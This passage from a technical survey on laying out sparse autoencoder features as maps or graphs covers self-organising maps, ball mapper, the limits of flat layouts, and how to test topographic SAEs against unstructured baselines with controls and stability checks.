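where $s_k$ is the distance on the grid from the closest cell, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. With $\sigma = 1$, the rate is 61 per cent of $\eta$ for a cell beside the closest one, 37 per cent for a diagonal neighbour and 14 per cent two steps away. At the end, each feature goes to the cell it matches best.

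This usually keeps similar features in nearby cells, but several features can share a cell while other cells stay empty. Getting one feature per cell, as in a topographic SAE, would take a further step, such as swapping features between cells. A full grid also hides boundaries, since a cell for contracts can sit next to a cell for recipes without a visible gap. Ubukata and colleagues add that the standard rule does not minimise any single smooth objective. Their version has an explicit objective and gives each data point a position that can fall between cells.

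A graph of the features needs no positions. The simplest kind links each feature to its nearest neighbours, which is the first half of UMAP. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses ball mapper, a method from topological data analysis. Ball mapper picks features as centres until every feature is within a chosen radius of at least one centre. The features within that radius of a centre form a ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. By default, the radius shrinks until no node holds more than five features.

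Ball mapper guarantees that the features in a ball are close to its centre, but not to each other. If two features each have a cosine of 0.5 with the centre and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is only 0.25. Features at the two ends of a chain of overlapping balls can be even less similar, though the chain that Yan and colleagues followed, from computer science to mathematics, is plausible.

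Links can also run from broad features to narrow ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses about 90 million recorded activation vectors to build such a graph for an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on Google's Gemini. Feature P counts as a parent of feature C if P is usually active when C is, but is also active on many other inputs. Cao and colleagues warn that tests like this tend to make very frequent features the parents of many others. The Gemini graph limits this problem by requiring P to be at least five times as likely to be active when C is active as it is overall, so a feature active on more than 20 per cent of inputs can never be a parent. The final graph has only 114,762 links, fewer than one per feature, so it must consist of at least 16,000 separate pieces, which a flat map would have to place next to each other despite the lack of links between them.

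Whether such a graph exists depends on the SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) applied a similar method to image SAEs, dropping features active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples and keeping only links with a conditional activation of at least 0.9. For matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time to explain what earlier features left unexplained, the graph was usually empty. Similar features in those SAEs are seldom active together. A map could still be built from decoder directions or labels.

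### Feature maps in use

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), published on the website of Google's PAIR group, includes a UMAP plot of 16,384 Gemma Scope features. Colours mark clusters, which a language model named, and readers can search for a feature or hover over a point to see its label. A large share of the features concern programming, which Hussein and colleagues attribute to the training data. They don't specify whether the positions come from decoder directions or from labels, so it is hard to tell what closeness on the map means.

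The choice of distance measure can affect where features appear on a map. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) shows recognisable clusters for physics, biomedical knowledge and cognitive biases, but features for special formatting tokens lie far from the rest. Goodfire suggests that these features may have an unusually large magnitude, or that the model may have memorised text that appears in every chat. If magnitude is the reason, the features' isolation is weak evidence about their meaning, and a map based on cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude, would probably not show it.

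Plots with tens of thousands of points also get cluttered, so Concept Explorer, the tool by Marcílio-Jr and Eler, shows the map in several levels. It takes random walks along the neighbour graph and makes the most visited features landmarks. The upper level shows only landmarks, and selecting one opens a map of the features it represents. In a dictionary of 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2, one landmark represented 20 features, with programming tokens in one area of the map and list separators in another. Within a group of punctuation features, the researchers found a rare one for dashes and list markers.

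This map is based on labels, and some of its structure may come from how the labels were made. Marcílio-Jr and Eler put double angle brackets around the token that had activated a feature so that the labelling model could identify it. Several of the resulting labels describe the brackets as part of the text, and one area of the map is described as containing "placeholder markers" of this form. Features could be grouped there because their labels share the same mistake. The paper demonstrates the tool with a single case study and doesn't test it on users.

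Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, did run a user study. Their tool uses UMAP with 15 neighbours to place 16,384 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B by the similarity of their labels, and lets users zoom between 10, 30 and 90 clusters. In one example, a user searched for features that were active on the names of superheroes, and the tool returned three besides the superhero feature. One was close to it on the map and responded to entertainment franchises, including Harry Potter, but not to Hercules. Another was in an unrelated area, and the texts that activated it had no common theme. The map therefore helped to separate features that co-activation alone had grouped together.

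The 12 participants rated the map view 4.5 out of 5 on average for helping them understand how features are distributed. One complained that it didn't separate relevant and irrelevant features clearly enough and suggested using the search query when drawing the map. All 12 were computer science students who had done research on language models, and none used a version without the map for comparison. The ratings therefore show that participants liked the map, but not that they found features faster than with a search box. Li and colleagues also note that UMAP becomes the largest part of the computation as dictionaries grow, although the interface stayed responsive with up to a million features.

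Yan and colleagues doubt that showing every feature at once makes sense, because many are low quality. Their SAE Semantic Explorer starts from a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday objects in 53 categories, and retrieves features with matching labels from Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 65,000 features per layer. It shows these features side by side in a UMAP plot and a ball mapper graph.

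One of their aims was to compare cosine similarity with similarity of meaning. They give examples rather than a correlation, and the examples are mixed. One node contains features for sugar, honey and bees, which makes sense as a link between food and animals. But a search for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News, whose nearest neighbour was a feature for wolves. The directions seem to reflect the word "fox" as well as what it refers to. The grouping also changes with depth in the network, with features for food and electronic devices mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separated at layer 25.

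The two views also disagreed in the middle layers, where UMAP showed two large clusters and ball mapper showed several smaller ones. In another case, UMAP misrepresented how close two features for music albums were, though they were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space.

### What a flat map must lose

Some distortion is unavoidable. On a square grid, a feature has 8 immediate neighbours, 24 within two steps and 48 within three. If it has 50 close relatives, at least two of them must be four or more steps away, even if the others fill every closer position. In practice they won't fill them all, because the feature's neighbours have relatives of their own.

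Placing features freely in the plane instead of on a grid doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a broad weekday feature is equally similar to the features for all seven days, and the days are less similar to each other than to the broad feature. In a plane, at most five points can be equally far from a centre and further from each other than from the centre. With seven days, some must appear too close together or at the wrong distance from the broad feature.

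A third dimension raises that limit from 5 to 12, which is enough for the weekdays. Each position in a three-dimensional grid also has 26 immediate neighbours and 124 positions within two steps, so the 50 relatives would fit. But a screen shows the grid as a flat picture, with some points hidden behind others, and three dimensions are still few compared with the 2,304 of Gemma-2-2B's activations. In that many dimensions, thousands of directions can all be about equally far apart, while on a plane only three points can be. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that methods that try to preserve every distance often fail for this reason, and that UMAP and related methods therefore concentrate on nearest neighbours.

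*Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* distinguishes two kinds of map error. False positives are points that are neighbours only on the map, and misses are true neighbours that the map separates. Flat maps of the Earth can make both errors. Cutting the map along the Pacific produces a miss, because Alaska and eastern Siberia end up at opposite edges. Pressing the globe flat from pole to pole avoids the cut but produces a false positive, because Tokyo lands almost on top of Adelaide.

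RBC Borealis' *Dimensionality reduction finally has quantifiable imperfections* describes a theorem about continuous maps, which never tear the data. It limits what share of the neighbours on such a map can be true neighbours, meaning points that were also close in the original space, and this limit falls exponentially with the number of dimensions lost. UMAP can avoid some false neighbours by tearing the data, but this separates points that belong together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports a suspected case of such tearing in a network that decodes radio signals, where UMAP produced compact clusters that matched no meaningful property of the signal. *FADEx* (2026) marked the true neighbours of one badly placed point and found them scattered all over the map.

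Biologists have argued about whether such maps are worth having. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, showed that reducing single-cell data from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two severely distorts it, and concluded that the plots do more harm than good in exploratory work. In a reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) agreed that the plots don't preserve distances, but found that they do preserve useful information about neighbourhoods and cell types. The reply is more relevant to browsing features, because a reader mostly wants to know what is near a given feature. A UMAP plot is still unreliable for judging whether law is closer to medicine than to code.

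A missed neighbour is worse for the reader than a false one, because nothing on the map hints that it exists, while a reader can usually spot a false neighbour within a few seconds from its label and examples. *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* (Venna, Peltonen and colleagues, 2010) treats reading a map as a search for similar items, which makes it possible to weigh one error against the other. A simpler remedy is to use a graph alongside the map. A graph can store all 50 relatives of a feature, and it loses information only when someone tries to draw it. The SAE Semantic Explorer does this on a small scale by highlighting the three nearest features when a user clicks a point.

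### Compared with a layout learned in training

A topographic SAE has the same limits, since its grid is just as flat. It also requires researchers to choose one relation between features before training. With a post-hoc layout, they can arrange features by label to browse topics, then by decoder direction to look for duplicates. This also works with existing SAEs, and redrawing a bad map takes far less computation than training another SAE. For browsing alone, a layout learned in training therefore has little advantage over one made afterward.

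Its potential advantage is that it can change the features. In the closest test so far, *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a graph of parents and children rather than a grid. They alternated between drawing a graph of an SAE's features and training the SAE to fit that graph better. For comparison, they drew a graph of an ordinary SAE's features for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, without changing those features.

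| Measure | Graph used in training | Graph drawn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| L0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 9.2 | 51.4 |
| Relations that pass all three checks | 69.6% | 40.6% |
| One parent: relation makes sense to a judge | 76.9% | 69.1% |
| Several parents: relation makes sense to a judge | 75.0% | 58.3% |

The three checks are whether the relation still holds on new text, whether the child adds anything its parents lack, and whether a language model judges the relation sensible without knowing which method produced it. The first two are close to what the training rewards, so a large improvement on them is expected. The language model's judgements are more independent of the training, and they show a smaller but still clear advantage, especially for features with several parents.

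The features themselves also had more effect on the model's output. For each letter of the alphabet, Shen and colleagues switched off the feature that best detected words starting with that letter. This changed the model's output score for the letter by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for the ordinary SAE. A post-hoc layout can't produce this gain because it leaves the features unchanged. Since the two SAEs had almost the same explained variance and L0, the result is also some evidence that imposing structure needn't make an SAE worse at its main job.

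Part of the benefit doesn't require training with a graph from the start. On a single fixed SAE, judging a feature's parents as a set instead of one by one doubled the share of multi-parent relations that passed the first two checks, from 32 to 64 per cent. In another test, the researchers took a finished SAE, drew a graph once and made one round of corrections to the features. That reduced absorption from 42 to 28 per cent and left explained variance almost unchanged. A researcher could try something similar with a grid by arranging the features of a finished SAE on it and then training the SAE briefly with a weak penalty.

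There is also slight evidence from vision models that structured training leads to clearer maps. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Liv Gorton trained a dictionary to represent how features change when an image is transformed, such as by rotation. A UMAP plot of this dictionary showed distinct families of features. A similar plot for an ordinary SAE trained on the same layer showed order within families but less obvious boundaries between them. The two plots used different distance measures, which could explain some of the contrast.

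None of this applies directly to a grid, because a graph can leave features unconnected. In the final graph by Shen and colleagues, 65 per cent of the features had no parents and no children. A grid would give each of those features eight neighbours. On a post-hoc map, this would at worst produce a misleading picture, but a penalty during training could change the features themselves to suit unrelated neighbours.

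## How should a layout be tested against an unstructured baseline?

An SAE trained with a layout can fail in three ways. It may reconstruct activations less well than an ordinary SAE, its map may be no more ordered than chance, or the map may be ordered but place features with unrelated meanings side by side. A test has to check all three and compare the results with an unstructured baseline, an SAE of the same size and sparsity trained on the same data without a layout. Measures for these checks exist in work on ordinary SAEs, topographic networks and data visualisation, but some of the controls proposed here are untried.

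### Is the SAE still good?

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compute it on text that the SAE has not seen in training, and a test of layouts should do the same.

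A small reconstruction error can still do damage if it removes something the model needs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight kinds of SAE test, therefore include a score for how well the model works with the reconstruction in place of the real activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss in predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction substituted, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10.0, the score is a nearly perfect 0.975, even though the rise of 0.2 in the loss means about 22 per cent more uncertainty about the next token. Zeroing a whole layer is so harmful that most SAEs look good by comparison, so a study should also report the rise in loss.

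The topographic SAE and the baseline SAE need to have the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each kind, with L0 between 20 and 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. Dead features also need to be counted in both, since an SAE with more of them has a smaller working dictionary.

Karvonen and colleagues also score automated interpretability, meaning how accurately a feature's written description predicts where the feature is active. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same trained SAE to measure how much such scores vary by chance. The table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that this noise would not explain.

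| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Sparse probing tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from very few features (one in these rows). Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features for one class (50 features in this row) and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

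Training adds more noise, because SAEs trained from different random starting weights also differ. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of one architecture with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best with each seed. Chanin also advises against using targeted probe perturbation and a related test, spurious correlation removal. Scores on both could fall as an SAE trained, and spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect synthetic SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones.

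A high score does not necessarily reflect learning, either. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to numerical summaries of satellite data. In one SAE, 94 per cent of live features matched at most one group of concepts, but so did 89 per cent in a baseline whose decoder stayed frozen. The gap was smaller on two other datasets, at 94 against 92 per cent on one and 98 per cent for both on the other. The measure also counts a feature as specific if it matches no group, as most did on those two datasets. An SAE with a frozen decoder would be an easy baseline to add when testing a topographic SAE.

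### Is the map orderly?

The simplest check is to plot the average similarity of two features against their distance on the grid. On an orderly map, similarity is highest at distance 1, falls over the next few steps and then levels off. Visualisation researchers use a related plot, the Shepard diagram, which *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* (2020) summarises with a correlation between distances on the map and in the original space. That correlation can mislead for a feature map because it mostly describes pairs that are far apart, which someone browsing the map would never compare. On a grid of 16,384 features, only about one pair in 2,000 is adjacent.

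Moran's $I$, which appeared earlier as a measure of clustering in TopoLM, needs one number $v_i$ per feature, such as how much more often it is active on code than on prose. The formula is

$$I = \frac{N}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,(v_i - \bar{v})(v_j - \bar{v})}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of features, $w_{ij}$ is 1 for grid neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all the $w_{ij}$. Six features on a ring with values $(1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1)$ have $I = 1/3$, while alternating values give $-1$. Larger patches bring $I$ closer to 1.

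Rathi and colleagues never compute $I$ after setting weak values to zero, because the resulting patches of identical zeros would inflate it. Dead features in an SAE can have the same effect. They all have the same value for any property based on activation, so if they cluster in one part of the map, $I$ rises even if the other features are in no meaningful order. It is safer to leave dead features out of the calculation.

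Trivial properties can also create order. *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) used Moran's $I$ to test whether the language model Mistral-7B has similar activations for the names of nearby places in the UK, Italy and four US states. The null hypothesis was that the activations for a place name are uncorrelated with those for its neighbours. But every prompt also named the country, province or state, so prompts for nearby places often shared a word, and the researchers expected some similarity from that alone. On a feature map, activation frequency could have the same effect. If common features gather in one area and rare ones in another, many other properties will look clustered too. One can check for this by shuffling positions only among features of similar frequency and seeing whether the original layout still has a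 higher $I$ than the shuffled ones.

Trustworthiness and continuity measure the two kinds of map error from the previous section, false neighbours and missed ones. *A New Method for Performance Analysis in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2017) credits them to Venna and Kaski. Trustworthiness, in the form given by *Improving Channel Charting with Representation-Constrained Autoencoders* (2019), is

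$$1 - \frac{2}{NK(2N - 3K - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in U_i} \big(r(i,j) - K\big).$$

$U_i$ is the set of features that are among the $K$ nearest to feature $i$ on the map but not among the $K$ most similar to it by the original measure. The rank $r(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the feature most similar to $i$ by that measure, 2 if it is the second most similar, and so on. Continuity has the same form, but it sums over features that are among the $K$ most similar to $i$ but not among the $K$ nearest on the map, and it ranks them by distance on the map. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) advises paying most attention to trustworthiness at small $K$.

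Both scores are easy to overrate, because a random layout of a large dictionary gets about 0.5 rather than 0. With 16,384 features and $K = 8$, a map on which each feature's grid neighbours rank only about 500th in similarity to it still has a trustworthiness of 0.97, even though none of the feature's eight most similar features are beside it. Also reporting the overlap, meaning the share of the eight most similar features that are also grid neighbours, would reveal this failure. Chance overlap is only 0.05 per cent on a grid this size. The neighbourhoods should also be small. *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* starts at 1 per cent of the points, which on this grid would include almost every feature within six steps.

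### The circularity trap

Any of the measures of order above is circular if it uses the same similarity that training rewarded. A pooling penalty rewards neighbours for co-activating, so finding that they do only confirms that the optimiser worked. The same is true of finding high cosine similarity between neighbours' decoder directions after training with a smoothness penalty on those directions.

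Testing on new text shows that the co-activation wasn't peculiar to the training text, but it still measures only co-activation. A French feature beside a cooking feature would pass again on a new set of French cookbooks. A test of meaning therefore needs both data and a measure that weren't used in training.

Co-activation can leak into written descriptions, although they seem to qualify. The language model that writes a description reads passages on which the feature is active. If two features are active together, the model may read the same passages for both and describe both as "recipes in French". To prevent this, one could divide the grid into four sets, by whether the row and column numbers are odd or even, and describe each set from its own quarter of the text. On a 128 × 128 grid with wrapped edges, no two neighbours belong to the same set, even diagonally, so their descriptions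 never come from the same passage. The drawback is that rare features lose three-quarters of their examples.

However, the quarters could all still contain French cookbooks. A stricter version describes each feature using only passages where its grid neighbours are inactive. If there are hardly any such passages, the feature is probably a near-duplicate or a narrower version of a neighbour, and such cases are worth reporting separately.

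### Do neighbours share meaning?

A model that turns text into vectors can compare the descriptions. If $t_i$ is the vector for the description of feature $i$ and $E$ is the set of neighbouring pairs, the score of a layout is the average similarity

$$S = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \cos(t_i, t_j).$$

Blinded judgements are a useful second measure because they can be made without feature descriptions. A human or machine judge sees passages that activate one feature, along with passages that activate each of five others, and picks which of the five is most closely related to the first. One of the five is its grid neighbour, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The judge must not know which layout a question comes from. The four wrong answers should be features that activate about as often as the neighbour, or the judge could succeed just by matching common features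 with common ones.

Neither measure shows whether a map helps people find features. A user study can test this by giving people a starting feature, asking them to find a related one, such as another feature about contract law, and counting how many features they inspect. Someone searching outwards from the start inspects up to $(2r + 1)^2 - 1$ features to cover everything within $r$ steps, so finding a target three steps away can take 48 inspections. A plain list of the starting feature's closest decoder neighbours might rank that target twelfth, so the comparison should include this list as well as another map. Someone other than the map's designers should choose the targets, preferably from labelled data.

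Labels can also replace descriptions. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) assigns each feature of an image SAE to the class of photographs that activates it most often. The paper uses these classes to measure how specific individual features are, but one could also count how often grid neighbours belong to related classes, such as two breeds of dog.

Synthetic data allow a stronger test because the correct neighbours are known in advance. Chanin's audit uses a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 true features, 10,880 of them arranged in 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and the children of one parent are never active together. The true directions are random, so related features are no more similar in direction than unrelated ones. One could train a topographic SAE with the recommended 4,096 features on these data and measure the share of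 neighbouring pairs that come from the same tree. On a shuffled map, that share would be less than 1 per cent. The benchmark would also test the earlier prediction that a pooling penalty places parents next to their children but brings siblings together only through the parent. A wider SAE would show how a grid arranges the 5,504 features that belong to no tree.

### When descriptions merely sound alike

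Automated descriptions tend to reuse the same phrases, which makes unrelated features look similar. Gerasimov and colleagues give the examples 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words' and 'the substring "wr" at the start of words'. A text comparison would rate these as close, though the features share little beyond detecting spelling. They found the word "substring" in 38.9 per cent of descriptions of features that rarely recur between training runs, and in 11.3 per cent for features that almost always recur. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 per cent, respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds of feature apart with 88 per cent accuracy from the descriptions alone.

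Features described as substrings are rarer on average, so a layout that separated common from rare features would put their descriptions, which share stock phrases, next to each other. Its score would rise above that of a shuffled layout even if neighboring features were no more similar in meaning. Subtracting the shuffled layout's score would remove the effect of stock phrases only if they were spread evenly over the map.

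To test whether a layout's advantage comes from the wording of the descriptions, one can restrict the shuffle to swaps between features with similar frequencies and similar stock phrases. One can also delete the stock phrases before comparing, so that only "Tor" and "wr" remain, or have a different language model write the descriptions in a different format. If the advantage disappears under any of these changes, it probably came from the wording. Blinded judges can also read passages instead of descriptions, since the passages contain no stock phrases.

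Wrong descriptions also add noise, which can hide real order. Gerasimov and colleagues restrict their word counts to features whose descriptions predict activation with more than 70 per cent accuracy. A layout study could do the same, but it should report how many features remain in each SAE, since the filter may remove more from one than from the other. Even a feature with an accurate description may not reflect anything the network learned. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high scores, as Heap and colleagues found for Pythia.

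### Which controls are needed?

Shuffling the features' positions at random gives the score that a layout would get by chance. The shuffle should only swap live features with each other, so that dead regions stay where they are.

The most important control is **a post-hoc layout of an unstructured SAE**, because it shows what a user could get without special training. Ranka and colleagues list a similar comparison, with a self-organizing map, as future work for their topographic network. The post-hoc layout should use the same grid as the topographic SAE, with one feature per position, and arrange features by the same relation that the penalty rewards. A layout computed from feature descriptions would do well on description similarity by design, so that test would be circular and favour the baseline.

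A topographic penalty may improve features for reasons unrelated to position. Jacquier and colleagues trained TopK SAEs that had no layout, adding an L1 penalty only to the activations that TopK had discarded. In one setting, a score for the similarity of the images that activate a feature rose from 0.189 to 0.290, while explained variance hardly changed (0.659 against 0.658). To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the layout, one could train an SAE with the pooling penalty but assign its features to new random positions at every step. The SAE would be under similar pressure towards sparsity, but its features would have no lasting neighbours.

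**A test should sweep the penalty's weight up from zero.** At zero, the SAE should match the unstructured baseline and its map should score no better than a shuffled one. If it doesn't, the test contains a mistake. Increasing the weight in steps then shows how much reconstruction worsens as the map becomes more ordered. The study by Jacquier and colleagues is a good model. They trained matched SAEs with and without each penalty, used three seeds for each setting, and chose the weight on validation data before reporting results on separate data. They also checked that the gains persisted on a different image collection. In their sweep, interpretability improved over a broad range of weights, so the result did not depend on one particular weight.

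### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A 128 × 128 grid with wrapped edges has 16,384 features. Each has eight neighbours and each pair belongs to two features, so there are $16{,}384 \times 8 / 2 = 65{,}536$ neighbouring pairs. Suppose the average description similarity over these pairs is as follows:

| Layout | Description similarity (invented) |
|---|---|
| Topographic SAE, trained positions | 0.30 |
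| Same features, shuffled positions | 0.10 |
| Unstructured SAE, post-hoc layout | 0.28 |

A paper that included only the first two rows could report that the layout tripled the similarity of neighbours, from 0.10 to 0.30. But a post-hoc layout reaches 0.28 without changing the training, so topographic training accounts for only 0.02 of the gain.

Even that 0.02 difference needs to be checked against the unstructured SAE's own shuffled score. If that score were 0.08, both layouts would be 0.20 above chance, and the difference would mean only that the descriptions of the topographic features are more alike in general, perhaps because they share stock phrases.

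Duplicate features could also account for the topographic SAE's higher score. If 5 per cent of its neighbouring pairs are near-copies with a description similarity of 0.9, removing them lowers its average from 0.30 to about 0.27. That is below the post-hoc layout's score, provided the post-hoc layout has no such pairs. Both scores should therefore exclude pairs with a very high decoder cosine, and the number of pairs removed from each SAE should be reported as a result.

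A fourth measurement, the score of a post-hoc layout of the topographic SAE's own features, would separate the effect of the features from the effect of their arrangement. Suppose this score were 0.34. Training would then have produced features that are easier to arrange than ordinary ones (0.34 against 0.28), but arranged them less well than an algorithm could afterwards (0.30 against 0.34). In that case, it would be best to train with the penalty and then recompute the layout.

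The large number of pairs can make the difference look more certain than it is. If the similarity of individual pairs has a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of an average over 65,536 pairs is only 0.0006, so a difference of 0.02 looks conclusive. But all the pairs on one map come from a single training run, and another run might give a different average. Treating the 20 classes and three seeds in the study by Ranka and colleagues as 60 separate cases creates the same problem. With five runs of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.006, and a difference of 0.02 is fairly convincing. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, the standard error doubles and the difference could easily be due to chance.

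### Should the test judge features or regions?

Several seeds are also necessary because SAEs trained on the same data don't learn all the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's own was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About half of the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in 5 per cent or fewer. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

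An SAE can score well on benchmarks without learning the same features as one trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, but only 2 per cent of features had a strict match at 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent at 50 million. Matches below the strict threshold can be poor. In one moderately similar pair, one feature was described as concerning medical topics and the other as concerning mathematical expressions and code.

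The figures also depend on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) distinguishes the share of features whose decoder direction has a counterpart with similarity above 0.7 from the share whose encoder weights also match. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Ghosh and colleagues compare both, which explains some of the gap between their results.

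Individual unstable features vary between SAEs, but together they span much the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. To show how this can happen, they created 80 artificial features with independent directions and 20 that all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, but each of the 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of directions can span the same plane, and each run produced a different set.

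This suggests that regions of a map might be reproducible even where single features are not, which would suit a reader who uses the map to find topics. The unstable features of GPT-2 fill the same large space in every run, equivalent to roughly 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, but this is little evidence that a patch of 25 features for, say, legal language would form again. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs with different features arrange temperature or colour in similar ways, which is closer to the evidence needed.

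A direct test would train several topographic SAEs and compare their maps. Absolute positions on these maps are arbitrary, so the comparison has to use neighbourhoods. One can take two features that are grid neighbours on map A, find their matches on map B and check whether those are within two steps of each other. By chance, this would happen for about 0.15 per cent of pairs. The test only works for pairs in which both features have a match. If features recur independently, 56 per cent of pairs qualify at a recurrence rate of 75 per cent, but only 8 per cent qualify at a rate of 29 per cent.

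For regions, let $D_A$ contain the decoder directions of a 5 × 5 block on map A, and let $P_B$ be the projection onto the space spanned by a block on map B. The share of the first block that the second can represent is

$$\frac{\lVert P_B D_A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert D_A \rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In 768 dimensions, two unrelated blocks score about 0.03. For each block on map A, one would search map B for the block with the highest score, then repeat the search after shuffling map B, because the best of 16,384 candidates will score above 0.03 even by luck. The blocks must stay small. A 28 × 28 block has 784 features, enough to span the whole space, and would match anything perfectly.

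A claim that one particular feature lies next to another needs the test on single features. The regional test is more appropriate for a map that people use to browse topics, and failing the single-feature test would matter little for such a map. The regional test should also include post-hoc layouts of several unstructured SAEs, because their regions might recur just as well.

These comparisons have to use the same type of SAE throughout. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, at similar sparsity, 0.3 per cent of features were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, against 9.8 per cent with TopK, though the L1 SAEs explained less variance (0.833 against 0.892). A topographic SAE that used a pooling penalty instead of TopK might therefore look more reproducible than a TopK baseline for reasons unrelated to its map.
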